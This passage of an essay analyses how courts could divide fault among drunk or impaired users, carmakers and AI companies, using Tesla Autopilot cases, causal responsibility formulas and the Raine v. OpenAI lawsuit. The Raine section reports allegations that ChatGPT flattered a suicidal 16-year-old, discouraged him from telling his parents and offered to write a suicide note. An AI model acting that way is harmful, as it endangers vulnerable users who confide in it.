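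Florida state senator Tom Leek proposed Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. The bill stalled in committee on March 13, 2026, but Leek could reintroduce it in a later session, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*. The site also reported that a firm that lobbies for Tesla in the state capital had recently begun working on liability for driver assistance.

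The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the latest step it records is its own brief, filed on July 9, 2026.

### What the 33% leaves unexplained

The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored the driver better, made the car brake or sound an alarm, and given better warnings. We can't tell from a single percentage which of these arguments the jurors accepted. They may have thought Tesla's failures were serious but only loosely connected to the crash, or closely connected but easier to excuse. They may also have compromised between higher and lower figures.

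In a podcast a few days after the verdict, Cummings said she thought the jurors had held Tesla 33% liable because they understood the technical evidence, and had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data from the crash. She was a witness for the plaintiffs, not a juror, so this is an informed guess. The plaintiffs had hired a forensic expert who recovered data that Tesla had said it did not have. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

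If Cummings is right about the punitive damages, that would help Tesla. According to the company's motion, Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew about the defects. Tesla says this evidence turned the jury against it on everything, including the percentages of blame.

The verdict is also little guide to how a jury would treat a drunk driver. McGee was distracted, and the plaintiffs could plausibly argue that three months of using Autopilot had encouraged his distraction. It would be harder to argue that Autopilot had encouraged a driver to drink before driving. But the safeguard that would have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road would have worked the same way whether the driver was drunk or sober.

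Tesla is also using the uncertainty about the jury's reasons to seek a new trial. It argues that when nobody can tell which theory a verdict rests on, the court must set the verdict aside if the evidence for any one theory was insufficient. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, the plaintiffs could lose the verdict because of insufficient evidence for the braking claim, which their own experts were least sure about, even if the jurors blamed Tesla only for letting McGee use Autopilot on that road.

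## Dividing blame with causal models

The Miami jurors never had to explain why Tesla's share was 33%. Supporters of the fourth view would rather calculate the figure. They write down how the harm depended on what each party did, work out what would have happened if one of them had acted differently, and derive each party's contribution from the result. Other people can then check the assumptions, which they can't do with a verdict. But the answer depends on how they measure contribution, and on whether they take a sober person or the actual drunk user as the basis for comparison.

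### The motorway crash as a model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, with equations that determine how each one depends on the others. We can model the invented motorway crash with three variables. U is 1 if the user fails to brake in time, S is 1 if the system fails to, and C is 1 if the car hits the woman. Otherwise, each is 0. Either the user or the system could have stopped the car alone, so the crash happens only if both fail, and the equation is C = U × S. To find out what would have happened if the user had braked, we set U to 0, leave S at 1 and calculate C again. C is now 0, so the woman would have lived.

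Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, used causal models to score causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In their election example, if a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of his voters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each voter scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

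In the motorway crash, removing either the man's failure or the system's, with nothing else changed, would have changed the outcome, so each scores 1.

Now suppose the stopped car is hidden behind a bend, so that even a sober driver would need an alarm to stop in time. The system never sounds one, and the man is too drunk to have reacted if it had. Either failure is now enough for a crash. Neither is a cause under the but-for test, but both are under Chockler and Halpern's measure. If the man were sober, which is one change, the crash would depend on the missing alarm, so the missing alarm scores 1/2. The man's drunkenness also scores 1/2.

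The scores add up to 2 in the first crash and to 1 in the second, so they are not shares of the blame. If a court read 1/2 as half of the damages in the alarm case, it would have no sensible way to read the scores of 1 and 1 in the other. The measure also gives both parties a lower score when each failure was enough by itself to cause the crash. That is reasonable if the score measures how much the crash depended on one party's conduct, but a lower score doesn't mean that either party behaved better.

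The scores rely on a definition of "actual cause" by the computer scientists Halpern and Judea Pearl. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Halpern and Pearl count an event as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it once certain other facts were held fixed. In the later version of the definition, these must be facts that were true at the time. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw caused the damage and Billy's did not.

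The same thing can happen in a car. Suppose a driver floors the accelerator, which overrides the emergency braking, and hits a wall. Engineers later find a defect that would have made the braking fail in any case. The driver could argue that the car would have crashed whatever he did, but the defect never took effect because he had already overridden the braking. If that fact is held fixed, the crash depends on his pressing the accelerator, and the defect did not cause it.

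### From one crash to crash rates

Investigators rarely know exactly how a crash would have gone if something had been different, so statisticians often compare crash rates across many trips. The figures in this invented example are crashes per million trips.

| | System works | System defective |
|---|---|---|
| Sober user | 1 | 3 |
| Impaired user | 8 | 30 |

Suppose an impaired user with a defective system has crashed. The probability of necessity, a statistical version of the but-for test, is the chance that the crash would not have happened without a given fault. Under two assumptions, it equals the risk added by that fault divided by the total risk, as Tian and Pearl (2000) show in *Probabilities of Causation*. It is (30 − 3) / 30, or 90%, for the user and (30 − 8) / 30, or 73%, for the system. These add up to 163% because most of the 30 crashes needed both faults and so count towards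 both figures.

The formula first assumes that there is no confounding, meaning that trips with the fault do not otherwise differ from the rest in ways that affect the risk. Drunk people tend to drive late at night, for example, so darkness may explain part of the gap between 3 and 30. Tian and Pearl use an invented drug to show how badly rates can mislead. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who take it die, against 14 of 1,000 who don't. The formula gives the drug only a 12.5% chance of having caused a given patient's death. But among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 takers and 28 of 1,000 non-takers die. At the trial's rate, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-takers already account for all 28, so both takers who died would have lived without it, and the correct figure is 100%.

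The formula also assumes that the fault never prevents a harm, which may be false of some driving systems. For example, Ford's decision to let its cruise control ignore some stopped cars probably causes some crashes and prevents others. Where the assumption fails, the formula gives only a minimum, so the system's figure could be anywhere from 73% to 100%. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a weaker assumption, that the fault never lowers the chance of harm. This suits events that involve luck, such as a drunk driver's reaction time, but Ford's decision probably violates it too, because it makes a crash less likely on some trips.

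Courts have often asked whether a fault more than doubled the risk, because such a fault was more likely than not a but-for cause. Both faults here meet that test, since the defect multiplies an impaired user's risk by 3.75 and impairment multiplies the risk in a defective car by 10. Courts can therefore use the test to find that each party's fault was probably a cause of the crash, but not to divide the loss between them.

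### Splitting the extra crashes

With neither fault there is 1 crash per million trips, and with both there are 30, so the two faults together add 29. How many of those 29 crashes we attribute to each fault depends on which one we add first.

| Order | Added by the user's impairment | Added by the system's defect |
|---|---|---|
| User first | 7 | 22 |
| System first | 27 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 17 | 12 |

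If the loss is $1 million, the maker owes about $759,000 when we add the user first and $69,000 when we add the system first. We can't use the order of events to decide which figure is right, because the man started drinking when the defect was already in the software but before the system failed to brake.

The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation. Here it attributes 17 of the 29 crashes (59%) to the user and 12 (41%) to the system, so the maker would pay about $414,000.

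Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, justify this average with three conditions for dividing a group's blame among its members. The shares must add up to the whole, and renaming the members must not change anyone's share. If a member contributes at least as much to every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, their share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. An earlier mathematical result shows that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage from each wrong depended on earlier wrongs, and found that it agreed well with some decided cases.

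*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same split by a different method. It sorts cases by what would have happened without each factor. A factor that was the only cause gets all the responsibility, and if both factors contributed, each gets half. Under the two assumptions above, the 30 crashes divide as follows:

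| Kind of crash | Number out of 30 | User's share | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both faults | 20 to 22 | Half | Half |
| Needs only the impairment | 5 to 7 | All | None |
| Needs only the defect | 0 to 2 | None | All |
| Either fault is enough | 0 to 2 | Half | Half |
| Would have happened anyway | 1 | None | None |

The four crash rates don't determine exactly how many crashes had each cause, but the shares are the same whatever those numbers are. If 20 crashes needed both faults, then 7 needed only the impairment and 2 only the defect, so the user gets 10 + 7 = 17 and the system 10 + 2 = 12. If 22 needed both, then 5 needed only the impairment and either fault alone was enough for 2, so the user gets 11 + 5 + 1 = 17 and the system 11 + 1 = 12. Neither gets a share of the remaining crash.

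Luo and colleagues give the example of a worker with lung cancer who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. Their formula assigns 52% of the responsibility to smoking, 46% to asbestos and 3% to the worker's background risk.

These are averages over many cases. For a single crash, an investigator has to imagine what would have happened with a sober user, with a sound system, and with both. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) makes this point and proposes using a second observed outcome to narrow the possibilities. In a car crash, that second outcome might be the driver's response to an earlier alert.

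### What each party knew and could have done

Nothing in these calculations depends on what the parties knew, or on how hard it would have been to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include both. In words, their formula is:

Blameworthiness = (probability of harm from the act − probability of harm from an alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

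The probabilities are those that someone would have assigned before the act. N is a number larger than the cost of the most expensive alternative, and the larger it is, the less the cost counts. If there are several alternatives, the score is the highest any of them gives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, saving him would have lowered the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0, but at so high a cost that Bob's blameworthiness can be close to 0.

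Suppose N is $1,000 and the man in the bar could have let a sober friend drive his car home and thanked her with a $30 dinner. The $30 reduces his score by only 3%. If he could reasonably believe that the system was sound, the risk counted against him is 7 added crashes per million trips. If he should have known about the defect, it is 27, so a clear warning from the company would make him almost four times as blameworthy for the same drive. His own opinion that he drives well after a few drinks doesn't count, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who discuss a driver who has had several beers, would not use the driver's own estimate of the risk.

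The maker's score is harder to compare with the drunk man's. Suppose the maker sold 100,000 cars that each make 1,000 trips, and 1 trip in 100 has an impaired user. The defect then adds about 220 crashes, 22 of them with impaired users, so the maker could be nearly certain that somebody would be hurt. If it could have fixed the defect for $10 million, and N is $50 million, its blameworthiness is about 0.8, while the drunk man's is about 0.000026. But the maker's score is for at least one crash in 100 million trips, and his is for a crash on one trip. Per million impaired trips, the defect adds 22 crashes and the impairment adds 27, so they add similar risk to a single impaired trip. The maker's score also depends on N. If N were $12 million, the score would fall to about 0.17. The formula is therefore better at ranking one party's options than at dividing blame between two parties.

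Individual scores can also fall to almost 0 when several parties are at fault. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference and his score is close to 0, although together they destroy the fishery. The missing alarm case has the same problem, since the maker can say the man would not have reacted to an alarm, and the man can say there was none to react to.

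Friedenberg and Halpern first score the group, based on what its members could have achieved together and what coordinating would have cost them. They then divide this score among the members using the Shapley value. In their example of a committee that votes down a good bill, a member who could have changed her vote at a cost of 500 scores 0.120, and one whose cost was 2,000 scores 0.073. A carmaker and a driver who have never met can still coordinate through the car, for instance if the feature will not start for a driver who seems drunk.

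### Which user to compare with

All of these methods depend on what a different action would have changed. When the user was drunk, we have to decide whether that alternative is what he could have done in that state or what a sober person would have done.

The choice matters in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024), which divides responsibility by type of error. It considers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. The paper calls an error inevitable if a human deciding alone would have made it too, and avoidable otherwise. It then assigns responsibility as follows.

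| Error | Flagged for the human? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | Yes | The human who made the decision |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

In law, the AI's share of the blame would fall on its maker. Qi and colleagues tested the scheme on 5,863 chest X-rays, using one image-recognition model as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system made 2 inevitable errors that the AI had flagged, 83 inevitable errors that it had not, and 73 avoidable errors. The model standing in for the doctor was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

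In the 83 unflagged cases, the AI's silence made no difference because asking the doctor would not have helped. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI's side responsible, because they think an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. Imposing that duty is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement rather than a causal measurement. The test also involved no real doctors, so it did not examine how tired or drunk ones would respond.

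To apply the scheme to driving, we can treat a request to take over as the flag. Suppose the car makes the request, the man is too drunk to respond, and the car crashes. He would also have crashed driving alone in his condition, so the error is inevitable and flagged, and he is responsible. If we instead compare with a sober driver, who would have avoided the crash, the error becomes avoidable, and the scheme assigns it to the AI and its designers. Holding the man to a higher standard perversely moves the responsibility from him to them. Qi and colleagues blame the AI's side for avoidable errors because it should have asked for help, but in this case the car did ask for help.

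With Shapley shares, the choice can reverse the result in the opposite direction. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, and they collide. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second 40%, and in their calculation one car stopping is enough to prevent the crash. The first car gets a responsibility score of 0.64, and the second, which was less able to stop, gets 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that both would have slid into the junction even if they had braked.

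If the first car is replaced with a driving system and the second with a drunk driver, and the chances of stopping stay the same, the system gets 73% of the responsibility that can be assigned and the driver gets 27%. With the 95% chance of stopping that he might have had sober, the driver would get 58% and the system 42%, so getting drunk cuts his share by more than half.

The maker's share also depends on whether the safeguard acts for the driver or needs him to respond. In the crash-rate example, the defect does much more damage when the driver is drunk, as a failure of automatic braking would. Suppose instead that the defect is the lack of an alert that drunk drivers would mostly ignore. Sober drivers still crash once per million trips with the alert and 3 times without it, but drunk drivers crash 29 times with it and 30 times without. The Shapley value now gives the maker 5% of the extra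 crashes instead of 41%. A maker could therefore end up with a smaller share because it relied on a safeguard that did little for drunk drivers.

It seems fair to judge a man who chose to drink against what he could have done sober, since otherwise each drink would reduce his share of the blame. But a maker should expect some of its users to be drunk, so it makes sense to judge its design against the people who will actually use it. The Shapley value partly does this by averaging what the defect adds for a sober user and for an impaired one. It takes the maker's safeguards as given, though, so a court would have to ask separately whether the maker should have chosen better ones.

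### When each side reacts to the other

Each party in these models makes one choice, but a real trip involves many, and the parties react to each other. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study sequences of decisions in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They found that Chockler and Halpern's score can be lower for a more persistent wrongdoer. In their example, an assassin poisons a victim's water. He scores 1 if he would never have tried again after holding back this time. He scores 1/2 if he would have poisoned the water at the next opportunity, because two of his choices would have to change to save the victim.

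By the same logic, a driver who would have picked up his phone a second later had he not already done so would score half as much as one who was distracted only once. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of scores in which a person can't reduce their responsibility by being ready to make more mistakes. They also used a simulated card game to test how much the definition of a cause matters. When they corrected two flaws they had identified in the standard definition, the total change in the players' scores reached 50% to 112%, depending on how they calculated responsibility.

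It is also risky to hold one party's behaviour fixed while changing the other's, because the first party may react to the change. If Ford had fitted a better monitor, the Philadelphia driver might have put her phone away, or she might have found a way round the monitor. The model's result depends on which reaction we assume.

For AI agents, researchers can sometimes test such assumptions directly. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that replace one step in the log of a failed task, rerun the steps after it and check whether the task then succeeds. Investigators could run a similar test on a car's software by feeding it the recorded sensor data. They can't rerun the driver, so they could not test, for example, whether George McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. A calculation that is precise about the system could therefore still depend on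 a guess about the user.

### Choosing the variables and finding the data

Chockler and Halpern concede that the equations for a problem are usually obvious but the choice of variables may not be. In their simplest model of the broken bottle, which records only who threw, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2. When they add variables for whose rock hit, Billy's score falls to 0 and Suzy's rises to 1.

Lawyers could exploit the fact that Shapley shares depend on how causes are counted. If a crash required both the driver's failure and the system's, each gets a 50% share. But the Philadelphia driver was drunk, probably looking at her phone, and speeding. If the carmaker's lawyer persuaded the court to treat these as three separate causes, all of them necessary, her share would rise to 75%. The victims' lawyer could likewise raise the maker's share by splitting its fault into a weak monitor, a missed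 hazard and an incomplete manual. Grouping each party's faults together as a single player prevents this, but people can still disagree about who the players are. If the bar that served the driver is included and was also necessary, the driver, the maker and the bar each get a third.

More parties also mean more unknown rates. Two parties have four combinations of fault, each with its own rate to measure, and five parties have 32. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, reduces the work by sampling some of the combinations. Researchers can do this in a simulation, where they can switch agents on and off. For drunk drivers, even four rates would be hard to obtain. Police records contain crashes and arrests, but a drunk person who switches on driver assistance and gets home safely usually leaves no record of being drunk.

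Causal effects are even harder to estimate for chatbots. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning does not show how many of them would have come to harm without the chatbot. People in distress may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would severely confound comparisons between users and non-users.

More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same observed behaviour and still differ on what would have happened otherwise.

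### Causes that are not faults

The motorway crash also depended on the woman's car breaking down in that lane. If we add the breakdown to the model as a third necessary cause, the Shapley value assigns her a third of the responsibility for her own death. Few people would accept that. We could include only wrongful conduct, but the model can't identify it, so somebody has to judge fault before the calculation starts.

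Fault may also affect how we weigh the causes that remain. Luo and colleagues try a rule for cases in which exposing a worker to asbestos seems more blameworthy than smoking. It gives asbestos 60% of the responsibility when both causes were needed, and some responsibility even when smoking alone would have been enough. With the same cancer rates, asbestos's share rises from 46% to between 56% and 57%. A rule that is harsher on smoking gives smoking 61% to 62%. If we apply the first rule to the driving example, treating the defect like asbestos, the maker's share rises from 40% of all 30 crashes to about 52%, more than half, with the same crash rates. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in each field.

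British judges have departed further from the arithmetic. Luo and colleagues cite a 2011 case, *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, in which asbestos at work had raised a person's risk of mesothelioma by only about 18%. The UK Supreme Court still attributed the disease fully to that exposure, because the exposure had materially increased the risk.

Some responsibility may not divide at all. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. The crashes that needed both faults are like this. Removing either fault would have prevented the crash, so an equal split is a convention. It is fair if the parties were equally at fault, but if one was reckless and the other careless, the causal structure gives us no reason to ignore that difference.

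*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that when people work with AI, a record of who contributed what can't determine whether a contribution was legitimate or who should answer for a harm. Not everyone starts with a neutral view of the causes, either. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI when the two swapped roles.

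Causal shares therefore work best as an aid to comparative fault. Courts already weigh causal connection alongside blameworthiness, so an expert could give jurors a causal share and the assumptions behind it, and leave them to judge blameworthiness. Jurors would then at least know whether they were assigning the driver 67% of the fault because he had caused more of the harm or because he had behaved worse.

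The calculation is most reliable when one party's contribution is close to nothing. If Tesla's data on Hans von Ohain's crash are right, Autopilot had been off for ten minutes, so a failure of its steering contributed nothing under any of these measures. That result would hold even if the model were wrong about many other things.

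## Whether impairment lowers the user's share

Courts have long judged a drunk person by what he could have done sober, but they have made different choices for mentally ill people and for children. Another rule can remove the user's share of the blame altogether if the maker had a duty to guard against the particular lapse that led to the harm. Lawsuits over chatbots raise all of these issues, because many of the users were ill, young or in crisis.

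### Drunkenness, mental illness and youth

American courts generally judge a person who chose to get drunk as if he were sober. They do not treat drinking as negligence in itself. California's standard jury instruction tells jurors that people who drink must act as carefully as people who don't, so a drunk person is at fault only if he did something a careful sober person would have avoided. In *Robinson v. Pioche* (1855), a drunk man fell into an uncovered hole in a pavement. The Supreme Court of California held that his drunkenness did not excuse the people who left the hole open, since he was "as much entitled to a safe street" as a sober man and needed it more.

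Blame, proof and incentives all support this standard. The man chose to drink, so we can trace blame for what followed back to that choice. The court doesn't have to work out how well he could still see and steer after his fourth whisky. If the standard fell with each drink, heavy drinkers would pay less than light ones. These reasons mostly don't apply if somebody spiked his drink, and courts then tend to treat him like a person who has fallen ill.

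Adults with a mental illness usually have to meet the ordinary standard too when they injure someone else, although they did not choose to be ill. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance* (1970), Erma Veith drove into a truck in Wisconsin while believing that God was steering her car. She had accelerated when she saw the truck because she thought she could fly like Batman. The state's supreme court would excuse a driver whose delusions came without warning, as it would a driver who had a sudden heart attack. But the jury had found that Veith had some warning, so her insurer had to pay. In *Bashi v. Wodarz* (1996), a California appeals court rejected the exception for sudden delusions.

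The American Law Institute's 1965 restatement of tort law gave several reasons for holding mentally ill people to the ordinary standard. Jurors would struggle to tell mental illness from bad temper or poor judgement, and defendants could fake it. Relatives and guardians would watch an ill person more carefully if his money was at risk. And someone who lives among other people should pay for the damage he does to them. None of these reasons implies that the ill person is to blame. California's Civil Code separates liability from blame by making a person of unsound mind liable for the harm he does, but not for punitive damages unless he could know that the act was wrong.

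Holding mentally ill people to the ordinary standard of care is meant to protect victims, but it can hurt them when a company is also at fault. Suppose a delusional chatbot user with no money injures a stranger, and several liability applies. The ordinary standard raises the user's percentage of the fault and lowers the company's, which is all the victim can collect. The restatement's reasons for the standard concern an ill person and an innocent victim, so they do little to justify moving the loss from a negligent company to its ill customer.

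Some courts are more lenient when the ill person is the one who was hurt, because there is no innocent victim to protect from him. They ask what care he was capable of taking for himself. The 1965 restatement exempted "insane" claimants from the ordinary standard, but the Institute's 2000 restatement on apportionment rejected special standards for claimants. Courts had developed these standards when any carelessness barred the whole claim, whereas a jury that can divide a loss can give an ill person a small share.

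The main reason for leniency toward impaired users is that they are less to blame. Incentives also support leniency, since the prospect of reduced damages will not make a man in a psychotic episode take more care. The difficulty is proving the impairment, though this may be easier in chatbot cases because the logs can contain months of the user's own words, written before anyone had a reason to fake an illness.

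Courts compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. In California a child under five can't be negligent. The reasons are again that the child is less to blame and that age is easy to prove. Courts hold children to the adult standard when they take up dangerous adult activities. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), the court applied it to a 12-year-old driving a motorboat, because other people on the water can't know that a child is steering. Asking a chatbot questions doesn't endanger strangers in that way, so a court would probably apply the children's standard to a teenage user. The Institute's 2010 restatement also lets jurors take account of a child's mental disability, but not an adult's.

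These distinctions could matter a great deal for OpenAI. Five of the eight lawsuits that plaintiffs first asked a California court to handle together concern a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the users' ages as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Jurors could make allowances for the two teenagers' youth, and perhaps for their depression. The other three cases may depend largely on whether the court is lenient towards adults who failed to protect themselves.

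### Lapses that the maker had a duty to prevent

John Bexiga, a young factory worker in New Jersey, was placing metal discs in a punch press by hand and working the press with a foot pedal, about once every ten seconds. He reached back to straighten a disc just as he pressed the pedal, and the press crushed his hand. The maker had fitted no guard. In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to let the maker use Bexiga's carelessness as a defense. The judges thought it would be anomalous to require safety devices and then excuse a maker for "the very injury the duty was meant to protect against".

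The same court extended the idea to hospitals in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988). Kathleen Cowan, a patient after a suicide attempt, seriously injured herself in the hospital. The staff knew she might harm herself and had a duty to prevent it, so her act could not count as contributory negligence. The court also accepted that a mentally disturbed patient's care for herself should be judged by her own capacity.

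Under the capacity standard, the patient's fault depends on how much she could have done, so she could still bear some of it. The protective-duty rule instead depends on what the defendant had promised or was obliged to guard against, and it applies even to a careless person who was not impaired, such as Bexiga. It rests mainly on incentives, because a defendant has little reason to prevent a lapse that is also a complete defence.

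That argument was strongest when contributory negligence barred the whole claim. Under comparative fault, a maker that omits a guard still pays part of the damages, and many courts think that is enough. New Jersey kept its rule after adopting comparative fault, partly because a worker at an assigned machine has no meaningful choice about the risk. A driver has more choice. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that Tesla should have guarded against inattention, but the jury still assigned the driver, George McGee, 67% of the fault for being inattentive.

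Courts are also less willing to apply the hospital rule once the patient has gone home. In *Mulhern v. Catholic Health Initiatives* (2011), the Supreme Court of Iowa held that jurors could consider the fault of a woman who had died by suicide while receiving outpatient psychiatric care. The jury had assigned 90% of the fault to her and 10% to the defendant, and her family recovered nothing because Iowa bars claimants who are mostly at fault. The court reasoned that outpatients keep responsibilities that hospital patients have largely given up.

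A chatbot user looks more like the outpatient. No company can watch him around the clock, and he can close the app and open another. A claim against the company faces a further obstacle in California. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent his death or refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it has no such duty either, because ChatGPT is even less like a therapist than a pastor is.

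But *Nally* was about failing to stop a danger that already existed. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user harmful information or talks him out of seeking help, the company has arguably added to the danger, and a product maker already has a duty to design for foreseeable users. The protective-duty rule fits what the user does in the chat better than what he does offline, because the company controls everything its chatbot writes but can't see what happens offline. If a safeguard should have kept the chatbot from giving a suicidal user certain information, it makes little sense to count his asking for it as his fault.

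In a hypothetical case, a California jury values a family's loss at $10 million, of which $1 million is economic. It puts 40% of the fault on the user, 50% on the chatbot's maker and 10% on other people. The maker owes $600,000 of the economic loss, which is the full amount less the user's 40%, and half of the remaining $9 million, for a total of $5.1 million. If the protective-duty rule removes the user's fault and the others keep their proportions, the maker's share of the fault rises to five-sixths. It then owes the whole $1 million of economic loss and $7.5 million of the rest, for a total of $8.5 million.

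### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors that August. Their original *Complaint* contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over the design and one over the lack of warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The fifth is for unfair business practices. The sixth, for wrongful death, covers the parents' own loss, and the seventh covers what Adam could have claimed if he had lived.

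The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT's design kept Adam talking. It says ChatGPT remembered personal details, expressed sympathy and flattered him, and that by the end he and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although they refused requests for copyrighted text.

Much of the case is about a change OpenAI made before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used. From July 2022, the company's guidelines had required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content promoting or depicting self-harm. The parents say that on May 8, 2024, five days before the release, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with rules requiring the assistant to give users space to feel heard, point them to crisis services and stay in the conversation. Other rules required it to assume good intentions. The parents also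 say that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch a day before Google announced a rival model.

This change is not necessarily evidence of bad design, since a person in distress may be better off with a listener than with a flat refusal, and OpenAI kept the instruction to encourage people to seek support. The allegation about testing is more damaging. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions on tests that asked a single harmful question, but scored only 73.5% on tests with longer conversations. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

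OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports OpenAI's argument that, if anything could count as a cause of the death, Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had contributed "in whole or in part". That wording leaves room for either a complete defence or a reduction in the parents' damages. A summary of the filing on the news aggregator Particle.news lists comparative fault among the defences, along with a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

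The company also disputed causation more directly. It claimed that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people had ignored his requests for help. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted selectively from his chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

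Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter less to his fault than to causation. Courts generally require a defendant to take an injured person as it finds him, so his vulnerability does not count as fault. But OpenAI can use it to argue that he might have died without ChatGPT. The reference to people who ignored him could help OpenAI in another way, because California lets a defendant reduce its share of the non-economic loss by attributing fault to others. Whether those people were at fault would depend on what he had told them and what duty they owed him, and his own account in the chats may be the only evidence.

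Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else and was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In a statement quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's side said that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of his life, when the chatbot encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note.

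The 100 referrals are the strongest part of OpenAI's answer, since they came during the conversations and pointed to the right kind of help. They are weaker evidence if the same conversations also contained discouragement. At several hundred messages a day, jurors would also want to know how often a referral came when it mattered, which would have to come from the transcripts rather than a total. In December 2025, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only a selected portion of the transcripts sealed.

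No court has decided who was at fault. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI before one San Francisco judge. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve cases until that judge was appointed and set no trial date. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected the judge to be appointed within days and more lawsuits to be filed. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

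### What the terms of use can do

OpenAI's terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. They also required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and included an instruction not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". The company can use such terms as a contract, as a warning or as evidence of misuse.

The terms of use are weakest as a contract. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Its supreme court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a car dealer could not escape strict liability by limiting its obligations in the sales contract. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), it struck down a release that a hospital required a patient to sign before admission, because patients had no real choice. Chatbot users have more choice than that patient did, but a rule against relying on ChatGPT for facts doesn't obviously cover a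 suicide, since the Raines do not mainly complain that ChatGPT told their son something false.

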